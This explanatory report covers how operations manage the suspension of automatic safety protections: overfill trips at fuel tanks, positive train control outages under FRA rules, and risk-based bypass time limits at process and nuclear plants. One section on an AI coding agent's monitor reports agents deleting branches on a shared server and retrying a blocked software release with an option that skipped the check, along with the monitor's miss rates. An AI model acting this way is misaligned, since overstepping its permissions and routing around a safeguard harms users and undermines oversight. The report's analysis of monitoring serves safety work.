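# Interim procedures when automated safety systems are switched off for maintenance, upgrades or retraining

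## What it means to switch off an automatic protection

Factories, railways, aircraft and large buildings have automatic systems that prevent accidents, limit them or warn of them. Examples include sprinklers and the brakes that stop a train after its driver passes a red signal. Such a system is called a protection if it is separate from the equipment that runs the operation. Protections need testing, repair and occasional replacement, very often while the trains keep running or the plant keeps producing.

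A suspension is the deliberate, temporary removal of a protection while the operation may continue. Different trades have different names for it. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which uses process-industry terms, lists bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting under one entry, while fire-safety staff call it an impairment. Interim procedures set out who may order the suspension, how long it may last, what replaces the missing system in the meantime and how that system is brought back. The problem has recently arisen in AI too, because developers now use trained models to monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions, and those models also need updating.

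### A tank that must not overflow

After a disastrous overflow in 2005, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint group of British industry and regulators, set four levels for tanks filled with petrol from a pipeline. The group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* sets the normal fill level as the point where routine filling stops. If filling continues, the gauge that measures the contents sounds a high alarm a little further up. At the high-high level above that, a separate device starts a shutdown, preferably by closing valves or stopping pumps without waiting for a person. At the overfill level, fuel escapes or the tank suffers damage. The gaps between these levels provide time to react. A pipeline delivering 900 cubic metres an hour adds 15 cubic metres a minute, so allowing ten minutes to react requires 150 cubic metres of empty space.

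The gauge and the staff who watch it are part of the tank's ordinary control. *Control systems*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes process control, which keeps a plant within its normal operating limits, from protection, which detects that the plant is leaving its safe limits and responds. The automatic shutdown at the high-high level is a trip, the usual name for a protection that takes the plant to a safe condition automatically. It consists of a sensor, logic that triggers the shutdown, and a valve or pump that carries it out, and on a well-run tank it goes years without operating.

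A demand is an event that requires the protection to work. For the tank, a demand occurs when the level reaches the high-high mark because the gauge has stuck or an operator has missed the alarm. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the protection does not work when a demand occurs. A trip that fails once in every 100 demands has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

Demands on an automatic protection mostly arise from failures of control, so the protection has to be separate from the control system. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit at a fuel terminal whose overfill protection depended on the same control system that ran the unit. When the control system failed, so did the protection. The valves stayed open, and liquid flowed through the unit and out of its air stack.

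Independence also makes it worthwhile to have several protections. IEC (2003), the first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". In the teaching slides *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, Honeywell safety engineer Prasad Goteti (2020) takes a pressure vessel whose controller fails once in ten years, with a trip and a relief valve that each fail once in 100 demands. Multiplying the three figures gives one rupture in 100,000 years, but the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Goteti also compares a design in which the controller and trip have separate valves with one in which they share a valve. The two designs look equally good on paper, but a shared valve that sticks open disables both control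 and protection, leaving no risk reduction.

An explosion at the Buncefield depot, north of London, led to the British rules. The regulators, known as the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority, explain its causes in *Buncefield*. The tank involved held 6 million litres and had both a gauge and an independent high-level switch. The gauge stuck at 03:05 on 11 December 2005. All three of the tank's ordinary level alarms depended on it, so none sounded. The independent switch was not working either, and by 05:37 petrol was running out of vents in the roof. The vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people but killing no one.

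An example tank of this kind holds 6 million litres and fills at up to 900 cubic metres an hour. Suppose the gauge and the operators both fail to stop the level reaching the high-high mark once in ten years on average, and the trip then fails once in 100 demands. With the trip in service, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years on average. The rate rises to once in ten years for as long as the trip is off. Both assumed rates come from Goteti's pressure vessel, and a badly run site could see far more demands. The Buncefield gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and each time only the supervisors' attention or luck prevented a demand on the switch.

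### Stopping, warning and recording

An automatic trip works without human action. When it is switched off, an accident it would have stopped will happen unless someone notices the danger in time and has the means to intervene.

An alarm only warns, so HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the operator as part of the protection, along with the sensor, the annunciator that sounds or lights up, and the valve or switch the operator then uses. An alarm can therefore be out of service even when its electronics work, if the control room is empty. In its guide to control systems, HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the right action in one demand out of ten, or one in 100 with exceptional care over design and training. If the electronics stop working, the operator can still act, but has to find out some other way that action is necessary. The danger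 is greater if operators usually rely on the alarm to tell them when to act. Supervisors at Buncefield relied on the alarms to tell them when to stop filling, so when no alarm sounded, it seemed to them that the tank still had room.

Recorders are a borderline case, because a log of tank levels counts as a protection only if someone reads it and acts. Losing the log makes the operation no more dangerous at the time, but it removes the ability to find out afterwards what happened, including whether a demand on the protection went unnoticed. The official investigation board for Buncefield wanted fuel sites to keep records of product movements, and of the operation of their overfill protection, for at least a year, so that the operator and the regulator could check whether the safeguards worked.

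All three kinds turn up in AI systems, sometimes within a single product.

### An agent and its monitor

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for instance by running commands and changing files on a computer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve such steps one by one. Users approved 93% of them and tended to stop reading what they approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, an AI monitor that fills the same role as the tank's trip by judging the agent's actions before the computer executes them.

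The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and changes to the machine outside the user's own project. It skips actions that only read or search files, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second pass reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot use it to persuade the monitor. This makes the monitor somewhat independent of the agent, but less so than a separate switch and valve, because both are Anthropic models. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the human what to do, or ends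 the process if no human is there.

Most of the dangerous actions Anthropic had in mind come from an agent that is too eager to help. In one incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it began deleting branches on the shared server. Each such attempt is a demand on the monitor, and each one the monitor lets through is a failure on demand. In a test on 52 real cases, the monitor missed 17%, or about nine. A sample this small is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged later. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle out data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

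A probability of failure on demand of 0.17 is much worse than the 0.01 assumed for the tank. The frequency of demands is harder to estimate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at one customer found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Most of those blocks could be false alarms, because if 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked at random, a session of 25 actions has nearly a 10% chance of containing a block. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents take 10,000 monitored actions a day and that one in 1,000 is dangerous. The monitor then faces ten demands a day and lets one or two through. Without it, all ten go ahead. Switching off the monitor for a day would therefore almost certainly lead to harm, whereas the tank would almost certainly be safe for a day without its trip.

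The same product has an alarm, a separate probe that scans the files and web pages the agent reads for planted instructions meant to hijack it. The probe adds a warning to the text but does not block anything. The session transcripts are the recorder. Anthropic needed them for the part of its set of 52 that came from actions people had flagged only after the event.

### Why protections come off

Testing is the least avoidable reason to switch off a protection. A high-level switch may sit idle for years, PSLG notes, and can develop a fault that nobody discovers until the tank is overflowing. Only periodic tests reveal such faults, and a realistic test of a working trip will shut down the plant unless someone first disconnects the part that carries out the shutdown. Repairs can also cause a shutdown, so makers of safety equipment build in bypasses. Emerson's *DeltaV SIS* has maintenance bypasses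 that let technicians calibrate, test or repair a sensor without causing a false trip. It also has bypasses for start-up, when normal conditions can look like an emergency, and these end automatically once the process has settled. Some suspensions can be avoided by design. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), recommends enough duplicate devices that technicians can repair one while the others keep the protection working.

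False alarms also often tempt people to switch off a protection, though this is a less respectable reason. People stop listening to an alarm that keeps sounding for nothing, and eventually someone silences it. The first pass of Anthropic's monitor, used alone, would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and users might well switch that off. Adding the second pass lowers the figure to 0.4%, but the monitor then misses more dangerous actions. Protections are also switched off for upgrades, which for an AI monitor often means retraining the model on new examples. Anthropic planned to keep collecting dangerous cases and improving the monitor, so it would be replaced routinely.

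In a planned suspension, someone decides to remove the protection, knows when it was removed and can put compensating measures in place beforehand. AIChE describes a compensating measure as a "planned and documented means for managing risk" while a plant runs with a known problem. For the tank, the measure might be a worker with a radio at the valve, or an operating restriction, such as a slower filling rate, that makes the operation itself less dangerous. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the IEC standard's clause requiring operators to apply such measures whenever a safety system is disabled for repair or testing.

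Unlike a suspension, a breakdown gives staff no chance to prepare, and it may go unnoticed. But one can turn into the other. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, people at Buncefield knew by early April 2004 that the high-level switch on the tank that later overflowed did not work. They kept using the tank, and a new switch did not arrive until 1 July. The breakdown became a suspension as soon as they knew about it. The new switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off, so a routine test could leave the switch disabled without anyone knowing.

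Unauthorised defeat is when someone removes a protection without permission, usually because it interferes with their work. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, quotes the 2016 edition of the IEC standard as calling for key locks or passwords on bypass switches, backed by effective management. Machines can also defeat protections without permission. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's monitor, a check blocked an agent from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

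When a protection is unavailable for any reason, it fails open if the operation continues without it and fails closed if the operation stops. The vapour recovery unit failed open. A tank fails closed if its inlet valve needs power to stay open and a spring shuts it when the signal is lost. It also fails closed if filling cannot start while the overfill protection is inactive, as IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, advises. For AI products, the choice is often a matter of settings. Failing closed is usually preferable for a tank, since petrol that stays in the pipeline harms nobody, although a valve that shuts suddenly can send a damaging pressure surge back up the line. But stopping is not always safe. IEC allows for processes that remain safe only while something keeps controlling them, and stopping one of these suddenly can itself cause an accident.

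## Deciding whether to stop, restrict or continue the operation

Before anyone switches off a protection, the people in charge have to decide what the operation will do while it is off. They can stop the operation, schedule the work for a time when it is already idle, keep a duplicate of the protection running, switch off only part of the protection, or carry on under operating restrictions. These options run roughly from least to most dangerous, so it makes sense to consider them in that order and move to the next only when one is impossible or costs too much. They can also be combined. For example, a railroad might replace equipment on one stretch of line on a quiet Sunday night, while the few remaining trains run slowly.

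### From stopping to carrying on

Stopping is the surest option where the operation itself creates the danger. A tank will not overfill while nobody is filling it, even if its overfill trip is off. However, stopping means lost production and, for some processes, is itself dangerous. It also helps less when the danger comes from somewhere else. For example, closing a warehouse while its sprinklers are off removes some sources of ignition, but a fire can still start in the empty building.

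Working in a natural gap, such as testing a tank's trip between two deliveries, gives nearly the same safety without the lost production. The IEC standard for the process industries supports this approach. Elliott's Schneider Electric paper on bypasses quotes a clause that requires designs to minimise the need to bypass the safety system "while hazards are present". The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2024), which regulates US railway safety, commended railroads that either stopped all trains until the work was complete or chose a time when none would run. The weakness of this option is that work can overrun. If the trip is still in pieces when a delivery is due, either the delivery has to be delayed or somebody has to choose a riskier option in a hurry.

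Operations that never pause can switch off the safety system during a quiet period instead. FRA has seen railroads choose the hours of the week with the least traffic. Fewer trains mean fewer chances of an accident, and collisions between trains should fall faster than the number of trains because each collision involves at least two.

A duplicate keeps the protection in service during the work. AIChE advises installing spare devices for this reason, and developers of AI monitors can get the same effect by running the old and new versions in parallel. Several types of train protection allow upgrades with no interruption, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Regulations Governing Certain Positive Train Control System Outages* (2023). Even with those types, however, railroads have had to switch the protection off for up to four hours during electrical upgrades. Duplicates help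 only if the work leaves at least one of them untouched, so a spare server is no use if it draws on the same power supply that is being worked on. If technicians have taken one of two duplicates apart, a fault in the other leaves no protection. Duplicates also cost money even when nobody is working on them.

When part of the protection has to be switched off, the rest can often stay on. Technicians can bypass one sensor instead of the whole trip, or a railroad can switch off protection on one section of line instead of the whole network. This limits both the number of people exposed and the kinds of accident that become possible. A note in the IEC standard, which Elliott also quotes, suggests capping the number of bypasses active at any one time. Shared parts limit how narrow a suspension can be. If one server supports every train on a network, all of them lose protection when it goes down.

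Continuing under operating restrictions is the most dangerous option, but it is often the only one left for an operation that cannot stop.

### The IEC test for carrying on

For process plants, clause 16.2.4 of IEC 61511 permits a process to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Clause 16.2.3 requires these measures to come with limits on the duration of the bypass and on process conditions such as pressure or flow. It also requires that operators know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and the longest it may last. The company must review this information regularly.

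An analysis of the example tank would start with the trip's hundredfold reduction in overflows. If a worker with a radio stands at the inlet valve instead and fails once in ten demands, as HSE usually assumes, the reduction is only tenfold, so overflows would be ten times as frequent as with the trip in service. Slower filling improves the worker's chances of preventing an overflow, because the 150 cubic metres of empty space takes 20 minutes to fill at 450 cubic metres an hour, compared with ten minutes at 900.

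Clause 16.2.4 sets no figure for what counts as adequate, so two companies could reach different answers about identical tanks. The answer also depends on how long the trip stays off. The test still rules out measures that exist only on paper. Under the clause, staff at Buncefield could have kept filling the tank with the broken switch in 2004 only after an analysis and with an adequate substitute for the switch.

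A plant's own analysis can account for its particular tank, crew and fuel. But it takes time, and the people who do it usually work for the company that wants to keep producing. On American railroads, by contrast, the regulator sets most of the operating restrictions in advance.

### Running trains without positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically when its driver fails to. In a typical version, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and compares them with limits received by radio from trackside equipment and back-office servers. By law, PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering track where people are working, and trains passing over a switch (a set of points) left in the wrong position. When FRA published its proposal in 2024, PTC governed nearly 59,000 route miles.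 The law requires it on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on the largest freight railroads' busier lines if those lines carry cargo that is poisonous to inhale.

The rules for trains that lose PTC on the way are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *PTC system use and failures*, section 236.1029 of title 49. Paragraph (b) sets these speed limits:

| Protection that still works on the line | Train | Limit (mph) |
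|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying cargo poisonous to inhale | 30 |
| No block signals | Any other | 40 |
| Block signals | Freight carrying cargo poisonous to inhale | 40 |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 |

Block signals show the driver whether the next stretch of track is clear. Cab signals repeat this information inside the locomotive, and automatic train control can brake the train if the driver ignores it. The limits are therefore higher when more protection remains. Normal top speeds for passenger trains range from 79 to 150 mph, so some trains on a line with automatic train control do not have to slow down. On a line with ordinary block signals, a train that slows from 79 to 59 mph has 56% of its original kinetic energy and needs less distance to stop. The limits are lower for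 poisonous cargo because a crash would be worse, not because one is more likely.

On some lines, positive train control (PTC) is the only means of sending drivers their instructions. There the dispatcher has to set up an absolute block, a stretch of track ahead of the train with no other traffic on it. Until the block is in place, the train may not exceed restricted speed, which means the driver must be able to stop within half the distance they can see and may never go faster than 20 mph. If two approaching trains can each stop within half the visible distance, they will not collide. This protection depends on the crew, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven recent accidents in which trains did not keep to restricted speed.

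The crew of any train that loses PTC on the way must also report the failure as soon as safe and practicable. If the locomotive's own PTC equipment is defective, the train may go no farther than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. A railroad can ask FRA to approve a different procedure if it is at least as safe.

### Asking to switch PTC off

The same speed limits apply to many planned suspensions. Until the end of 2022, a railroad could switch PTC off for repair or maintenance after giving FRA seven days' notice. Railroads now have to request approval, FRA normally has 45 days to decide, and the public can comment. In its 2023 notice, FRA listed conditions it might attach, including the speed limits in the table, scheduling the suspension for when it poses the least risk, seven days' notice of the exact hours, warnings to train crews, and a return to service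 no later than the approved time.

FRA found that these requests often left out what it needed to know. In October 2024, it proposed that each request to run trains with PTC switched off should contain nine more items:

1. why the work makes it technically necessary to switch PTC off;
2. which stretches of track and which PTC functions the suspension would affect, with an analysis showing that this choice poses less risk than the alternatives;
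3. how the suspension serves the public interest and is consistent with railroad safety;
4. when it would take place, with an analysis showing that other times would pose more risk;
5. why it could not be shorter, allowing for the work, the testing and the return to service;
6. what kinds of trains would run, and how often;
7. the speed limit for each train, and any other operating restrictions;
8. the additional measures against each of the four kinds of accident that PTC prevents;
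9. confirmation that every railroad affected will tell its dispatchers, train crews and track workers where and when PTC will be off and what they must do.

As of 8 July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations did not contain the proposal, and the paragraph FRA wanted to rewrite still included the expired exceptions.

A railroad that answered all nine items would have considered most of the options above. FRA expects a request only where stopping the trains is not feasible, and the railroad then has to justify the place, time, length and restrictions. The item on the four kinds of accident is the most useful, because a lower speed limit does not correct a switch left in the wrong position. FRA's example of a full answer combines an absolute block against collisions, another technology to enforce the speed limits, no work on the track, and separate protection for the switches.

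The same proposal applies this approach to a single locomotive whose PTC equipment has broken. At present, a commuter railroad has to haul it to the workshop with another locomotive that has working PTC. Under the proposal, it could travel on its own without passengers, at no more than 49 mph, with an absolute block in front of it and nobody working on the route. If no system monitors the switches, somebody would have to check each one before the locomotive passes over it. These measures cover all four kinds of accident, but Amtrak expected each use of the exception to waste a few hundred thousand dollars of work. It estimated that a track gang costs $23,000 to $35,000 a shift, according to January 2025 comments from the Association of American Railroads and the American Short Line and Regional Railroad Association.

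### What running without PTC is worth

In its cost estimate for the proposal, FRA expected about 15 requests a year. Two would come from freight railroads, with five trains running during each suspension. Ten would come from passenger railroads for suspensions of up to a day, with 12 trains each. The other three would be for suspensions lasting days, with 1,700 trains each. In total, 5,230 trains a year would run without PTC, 5,100 of them (98%) during the three long suspensions. If not every request can be examined closely, the long suspensions should get the most scrutiny.

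FRA estimated that keeping these trains running is worth $8.6 million a year. Almost all of that is passenger fares, which it reduced to allow for the lower speeds. The estimate leaves out fuel and other running costs. FRA weighed it against the costs of preparing and reviewing the requests, but did not include a figure for the added risk of an accident. FRA reports no accidents in connection with such requests between 2022 and early 2024. If traffic was similar to its forecast, about 10,000 of these trains ran in that period. That record is compatible with a true accident rate as high as about one in 3,500 trains, so it is too short to show that running without PTC is nearly as safe as running with it.

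The two associations objected to most of the nine items as duplicative, vague or unrelated to safety. Their best argument is that a slow procedure could delay updates that make PTC safer or more secure, leaving the old software or hardware in service. The 45 days begin only when FRA has a complete request, several of the items require judgement, and a railroad cannot predict when it will be able to schedule the work. The associations proposed that a railroad give 15 days' notice and go ahead if FRA does not object. They also pointed out that large freight railroads run 24 hours a day, every day, and argued that FRA cannot judge when one of them could stop.

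Other parts of the objection are weaker. The associations wrote that the type of cargo has no bearing on the safety of the train during a suspension. Cargo may not affect the chance of a collision, but it does affect how many people a collision could kill, which is why existing speed limits already distinguish between cargoes. The associations also noted that railroads operate safely every day on lines without PTC. But Congress required PTC on the lines where an accident could do the most harm, so the record of other lines is weak evidence of how safely these lines would run without it.

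### When PTC will not start

Currently, a train whose PTC fails after departure can continue at reduced speed, but one whose PTC fails to start before departure generally may not leave. This is sensible for a single train, because a train out on the line has to get somewhere, while one that has not left can wait or use another locomotive. But a back office server outage can hold up every train on the network. In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, and FRA knew of eight outages that each affected several trains.

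For such widespread failures, FRA proposed two tiers of restrictions. During the first 24 hours, trains could leave and run under the existing limits in the table. After that, they could not exceed restricted speed. A train with a fault in its own equipment would not qualify, and FRA could withdraw the permission from a railroad whose outages kept recurring. The second tier is meant to protect the trains and to push railroads and their suppliers to repair the system quickly.

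The difference between the tiers is large. Ignoring stops, a 60-mile journey takes 46 minutes at 79 mph, 61 minutes at 59 mph and three hours at 20 mph. Eight commuter railroads nevertheless supported having two tiers. A day at the higher limits would let them take that morning's passengers home in the evening and warn everyone about the next day's service. Two of them had recently had outages of about two hours, well within the first tier.

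The freight railroads objected. Their associations wrote that restricted speed after 24 hours would be "tantamount to shutting down the railroad" because trains would not reach the next crew change in time and there would not be enough spare crews. One large railroad calculated that even the existing limits would delay its most urgent trains by more than nine hours and lengthen journeys by about 25% overall. On this view, railroads already have strong reasons to make repairs quickly, and a stricter limit would not speed up a difficult repair. The associations added that if the existing limits are safe enough for the first 24 hours, they are safe enough afterwards.

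The total risk of running without PTC grows with every hour, and people can reasonably accept for one day a risk that they would not accept for a month. But the risk on each journey is no greater in hour 25 than in hour 24, so nothing about the trains requires a sudden change at that point. FRA did not calculate the 24-hour limit from these risks. It presented the limit as a balance between keeping trains moving and restoring PTC, and another number would have served the same purpose.

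The rail unions worried, by contrast, that permission to keep running would reduce safety or let railroads put off repairs. The train drivers' union BLET and the signalmen's union feared that a railroad might send a defective locomotive to a distant workshop when a nearer one was available. FRA responded by limiting such journeys to the next designated repair point. In reply to the unions' general charge, the associations said FRA had not pointed to a single case of a railroad unreasonably delaying PTC's return after planned work. They added that railroads have a financial motive to restore PTC, because some fuel-saving systems work only with it. An average Union Pacific train from Chicago to Los Angeles would burn over 600 more gallons without such a system.

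The two sides had already disagreed in July 2024, when five railroads asked FRA to approve standing procedures for unplanned outages. BLET complained that the railroads wanted higher speed limits during outages without evidence that the higher limits were safe. The Transportation Trades Department's *Labor Opposes Railroads' Attempt to Curtail Regulatory Process* (2024), a letter from a federation of transport unions, argued that the railroads were treating ordinary outages as emergencies and that such rules should be made through formal rulemaking. FRA denied the request.

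By the railroads' own count, which the letter includes, unplanned outages in 2023 affected four of the largest freight railroads and lasted just over two and a half days in total, so at most two outages can have lasted longer than 24 hours. The second tier would therefore rarely apply, at least to the largest railroads, which weakens the arguments that it would be ruinous or that it would do much for safety. It would matter most in an exceptional failure, such as a cyberattack, when the repair may take days despite the railroad's best efforts.

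### Outages in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025) describes how the existing procedure was used during an outage in Florida. On 5 December 2025, the back office servers of Brightline, a passenger railroad, and of Florida East Coast Railway went down. Both companies applied to the agency and received conditional approval that day to run without positive train control until 11:59 p.m. on 8 December, subject to speed limits and other restrictions. The rules allow the agency to decide this quickly in an emergency. The public could still comment until 19 December, 11 days after the approval expired.

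FRA gave its approval in less than a day in this case, which weakens the claim that railroads need standing permission to avoid being stranded. But the quick approval depended on officials being available at once and judging restrictions for two networks within hours. Under the proposed rule, both companies could have started running without asking. However, they would have had to drop to restricted speed after 24 hours if the outage had lasted that long, whereas the approval they received covered more than three days.

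Planned work raises less urgent questions. Metra, the Chicago commuter railroad, asked in February 2026 to switch PTC off twice for network maintenance and new firewall hardware, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Northeast Illinois Regional Corporation's Request To Amend Its Positive Train Control System* (2026). The freight railroads' complaint about delay is strongest for work like the firewall installation, because PTC may be easier to attack until the new hardware is in place.

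To avoid a separate request for each routine job, Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, asked in October 2025 to switch off one of its positive train control (PTC) systems every quarter, plus two more times a year, until December 2030 to upgrade the back office. The Federal Railroad Administration's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation's Request To Amend Its Positive Train Control System* (2025) gives the expected length as about two hours for the quarterly suspensions and three for the others, with maximums of three and four hours. Even if every suspension ran to its maximum, the system would be off for 20 hours a year, or about 0.2% of the time.

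The unions asked FRA to refuse, objecting in the Transportation Trades Department's *TTD Urges FRA to Reject Amtrak's Request for Recurring Positive Train Control* (2025) that five years is a very long time, that circumstances could change, and that the public should be able to comment on each suspension. The total number of hours is small enough that it matters less than which trains are running at the time. A three-hour suspension with no trains on the line adds almost no risk, while the same three hours in the evening rush could expose thousands of passengers. An approval that lasts until 2030 would have to rely on a timetable that does not exist yet, unless FRA made Amtrak justify the hours again before each suspension. Amtrak has also continued to ask for individual approvals, including a February 2026 request for a single suspension to upgrade a back office server, according to the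 Federal Railroad Administration's *The National Railroad Passenger Corporation's (Amtrak) Request to Amend Its Positive Train* (2026).

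## Calculating the added risk and setting a time limit

The longer an operation runs without a protection, the more likely it is to need that protection before it is restored, so someone has to set a time limit. Process plants and nuclear plants often calculate the limit from the risk that the suspension adds, while airlines and hospitals mostly look up a fixed number of hours or days.

### The basic calculation

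The probability of an accident during a suspension is roughly:

demand rate × duration × probability that whatever remains fails

If the demand rate is per year, the duration has to be in years. If nothing remains to meet a demand, the last factor is 1. The added risk is the result minus the risk over the same period with the protection on.

The example tank's risk of overflowing is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year, with its trip in service, and 0.1 a year with the trip off and nothing in its place. An eight-hour suspension lasts 0.00091 of a year, so it adds about 0.00009 to the risk, or one chance in 11,000. The table repeats the calculation for longer suspensions and for two changes in the assumptions.

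| Time off | Nothing in the trip's place | Watcher who misses one demand in ten | Nothing in its place, ten times as many demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.00009 | 0.000008 | 0.0009 |
| 7 days | 0.0019 | 0.00017 | 0.019 |
| 7 months | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.58 |

One day without the trip carries as much risk as 100 days with it. A working shift therefore adds about a month's worth of normal risk, a week adds almost two years' worth, and seven months adds 58 years' worth.

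A watcher at the valve cuts the added risk by a factor of 11 if they catch nine demands in ten. But work on the tank can also cause demands, for example when a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position. If the work makes demands ten times as frequent, the added risk goes back to the figures for an unprotected tank, even with the watcher.

The multiplication gives the expected number of accidents, which is close to the chance of at least one accident only when the result is small. For seven months with ten times as many demands, it gives 0.58, but the chance of at least one accident is 0.44. When the result is 0.058, the difference is too small to matter.

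To set a time limit, the owner chooses how much added risk to accept and divides it by the increase in the yearly accident rate. Suppose the tank's owner will accept a tenth of a normal year's risk, or 0.0001. If nothing replaces the trip, the accident rate rises by 0.099 a year and the limit is just under nine hours. With the watcher in place, the rate rises by only 0.009 a year and the limit is four days. This calculation cannot determine whether a tenth is the right amount to accept.

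### Time limits for bypasses at process plants

*Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) gives one way to set a time limit for bypassing an independent protection layer (IPL). William Bridges, a process-safety consultant, presented it as a poster at an AIChE conference. Engineers usually know a layer's probability of failure on demand only to the nearest power of ten, so a figure of 0.01 stands for anything between about 0.003 and 0.03. Bridges allows a bypass to last until it pushes the layer's average probability of failure for the year out of the range for its figure.

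Bridges and Massello (2025) give the fuller version of the method in *Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service*. A trip that is off for a fraction *f* of the year fails every demand during that time and 1% of demands otherwise, so its average probability of failure is *f* + 0.01 × (1 − *f*). This average reaches 0.032, the midpoint between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, when *f* is about 0.022, or eight days. The same calculation gives 80 days for a protection that fails once in ten demands and 19 hours for one that fails once in 1,000. The 2022 poster gave 73 days, 7.3 days and 0.73 days because Bridges rounded 3.2 down to 3. All these limits assume that nothing takes the protection's place while it is off.

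Eight days without its trip would raise the example tank's risk for the year from 0.001 to about 0.0032. Bridges and Massello treat any increase smaller than this tripling as statistically insignificant, but their threshold is a rounding convention, not the result of a statistical test. Uncertainty about the size of a risk does not make a known increase in it smaller. If the trip's true probability of failure was already 0.03, eight days off would raise the average to about 0.05, well outside the band.

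The limit is also based only on how reliable the protection normally is. A trip that fails once in ten demands may stay off ten times as long as one that fails once in 100, although neither protects the plant while it is off. On the same tank, switching off the weaker trip for its limit of 80 days would add about nine times as much risk as switching off the better trip for its limit of eight days. The longer limit makes sense only if designers have reserved weaker trips for rarer or less serious accidents.

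The method's main advantage is that it saves work and sets the limit before anyone is under pressure. Most companies assess each bypass separately. Bridges and Massello describe a site with about 1,000 staff and ten production plants where these assessments overwhelmed the people competent to do them. Their clients also complained that the results were often too cautious or too optimistic. A table prepared in advance avoids both problems, although Bridges and Massello still want companies to strongly discourage bypasses.

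The table needs rules to go with it. Bridges and Massello suggest one bypass a year for each protection, and they would never bypass two layers that protect against the same accident at the same time. Companies can choose the averaging period. If a trip is tested every five years and the company averages over all five, the eight days become 40, which it could use in a single bypass. Bridges and Massello's own firm averages over one year.

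The consultancy Kenexis instead recommends basing the limit on the trip's design calculations. Designers who calculate a trip's reliability usually assume some time out of service for repair or testing, and Kenexis would limit each bypass to that time so that the plant's practice matches the calculations. Three days out of service a year add 0.008 to a trip's probability of failure on demand, which is most of the allowance if the target is 0.01.

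The ban on bypassing two layers at once follows from the basic calculation. Goteti's pressure vessel, which ruptures once in 100,000 years with both protections in service, would rupture once in 1,000 years with only one and once in ten years with neither. A day with both bypassed therefore adds about 50 times as much risk as two days with one bypassed.

### Calculated limits at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have many more protections than a tank, and often have several out of service together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, gives each plant fixed limits on how long its safety equipment can be out of service. In one example from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a plant with one subsystem out of service has seven days to restore it. If it doesn't, it must shut the reactor down within the next six hours.

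In 2007 NRC accepted a method that lets plants calculate a longer limit. The method comes from a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The current version of the guide, known as NEI 06-09, is *Risk Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 4b* (2012). A plant needs NRC's approval before using the method, and plants are still applying. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio applied in July 2026 through Vistra's *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications* (2026).

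The calculation is the same division as for the tank:

allowed time = 0.00001 ÷ increase in yearly core-damage frequency

Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. The plant's risk model combines the failure rates of thousands of components to give the yearly frequency of core damage, both with the equipment out of service and with everything available. The budget of 0.00001 is one chance in 100,000 of core damage for the whole outage. A separate budget covers large early releases of radioactivity. The allowed time can never exceed 30 days.

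If taking a pump out of service raises the core-damage frequency by 0.0002 a year, a risk budget of 0.00001 lasts 0.05 of a year, so the pump may stay out for 18 days instead of the fixed seven. If the increase were only 0.00005 a year, the budget would last 73 days, but the cap would limit the outage to 30.

Well before the limit, the plant must take extra precautions, such as postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), a procedure for its inspectors, sets the threshold for these precautions at one chance in a million. That is a tenth of the budget, and NRC mentioned the same proportion when it questioned an early draft of the guide. In the pump example, the plant reaches this threshold after nearly two days. If staff can see beforehand that planned work will last longer, they must start the precautions at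 the earliest appropriate time.

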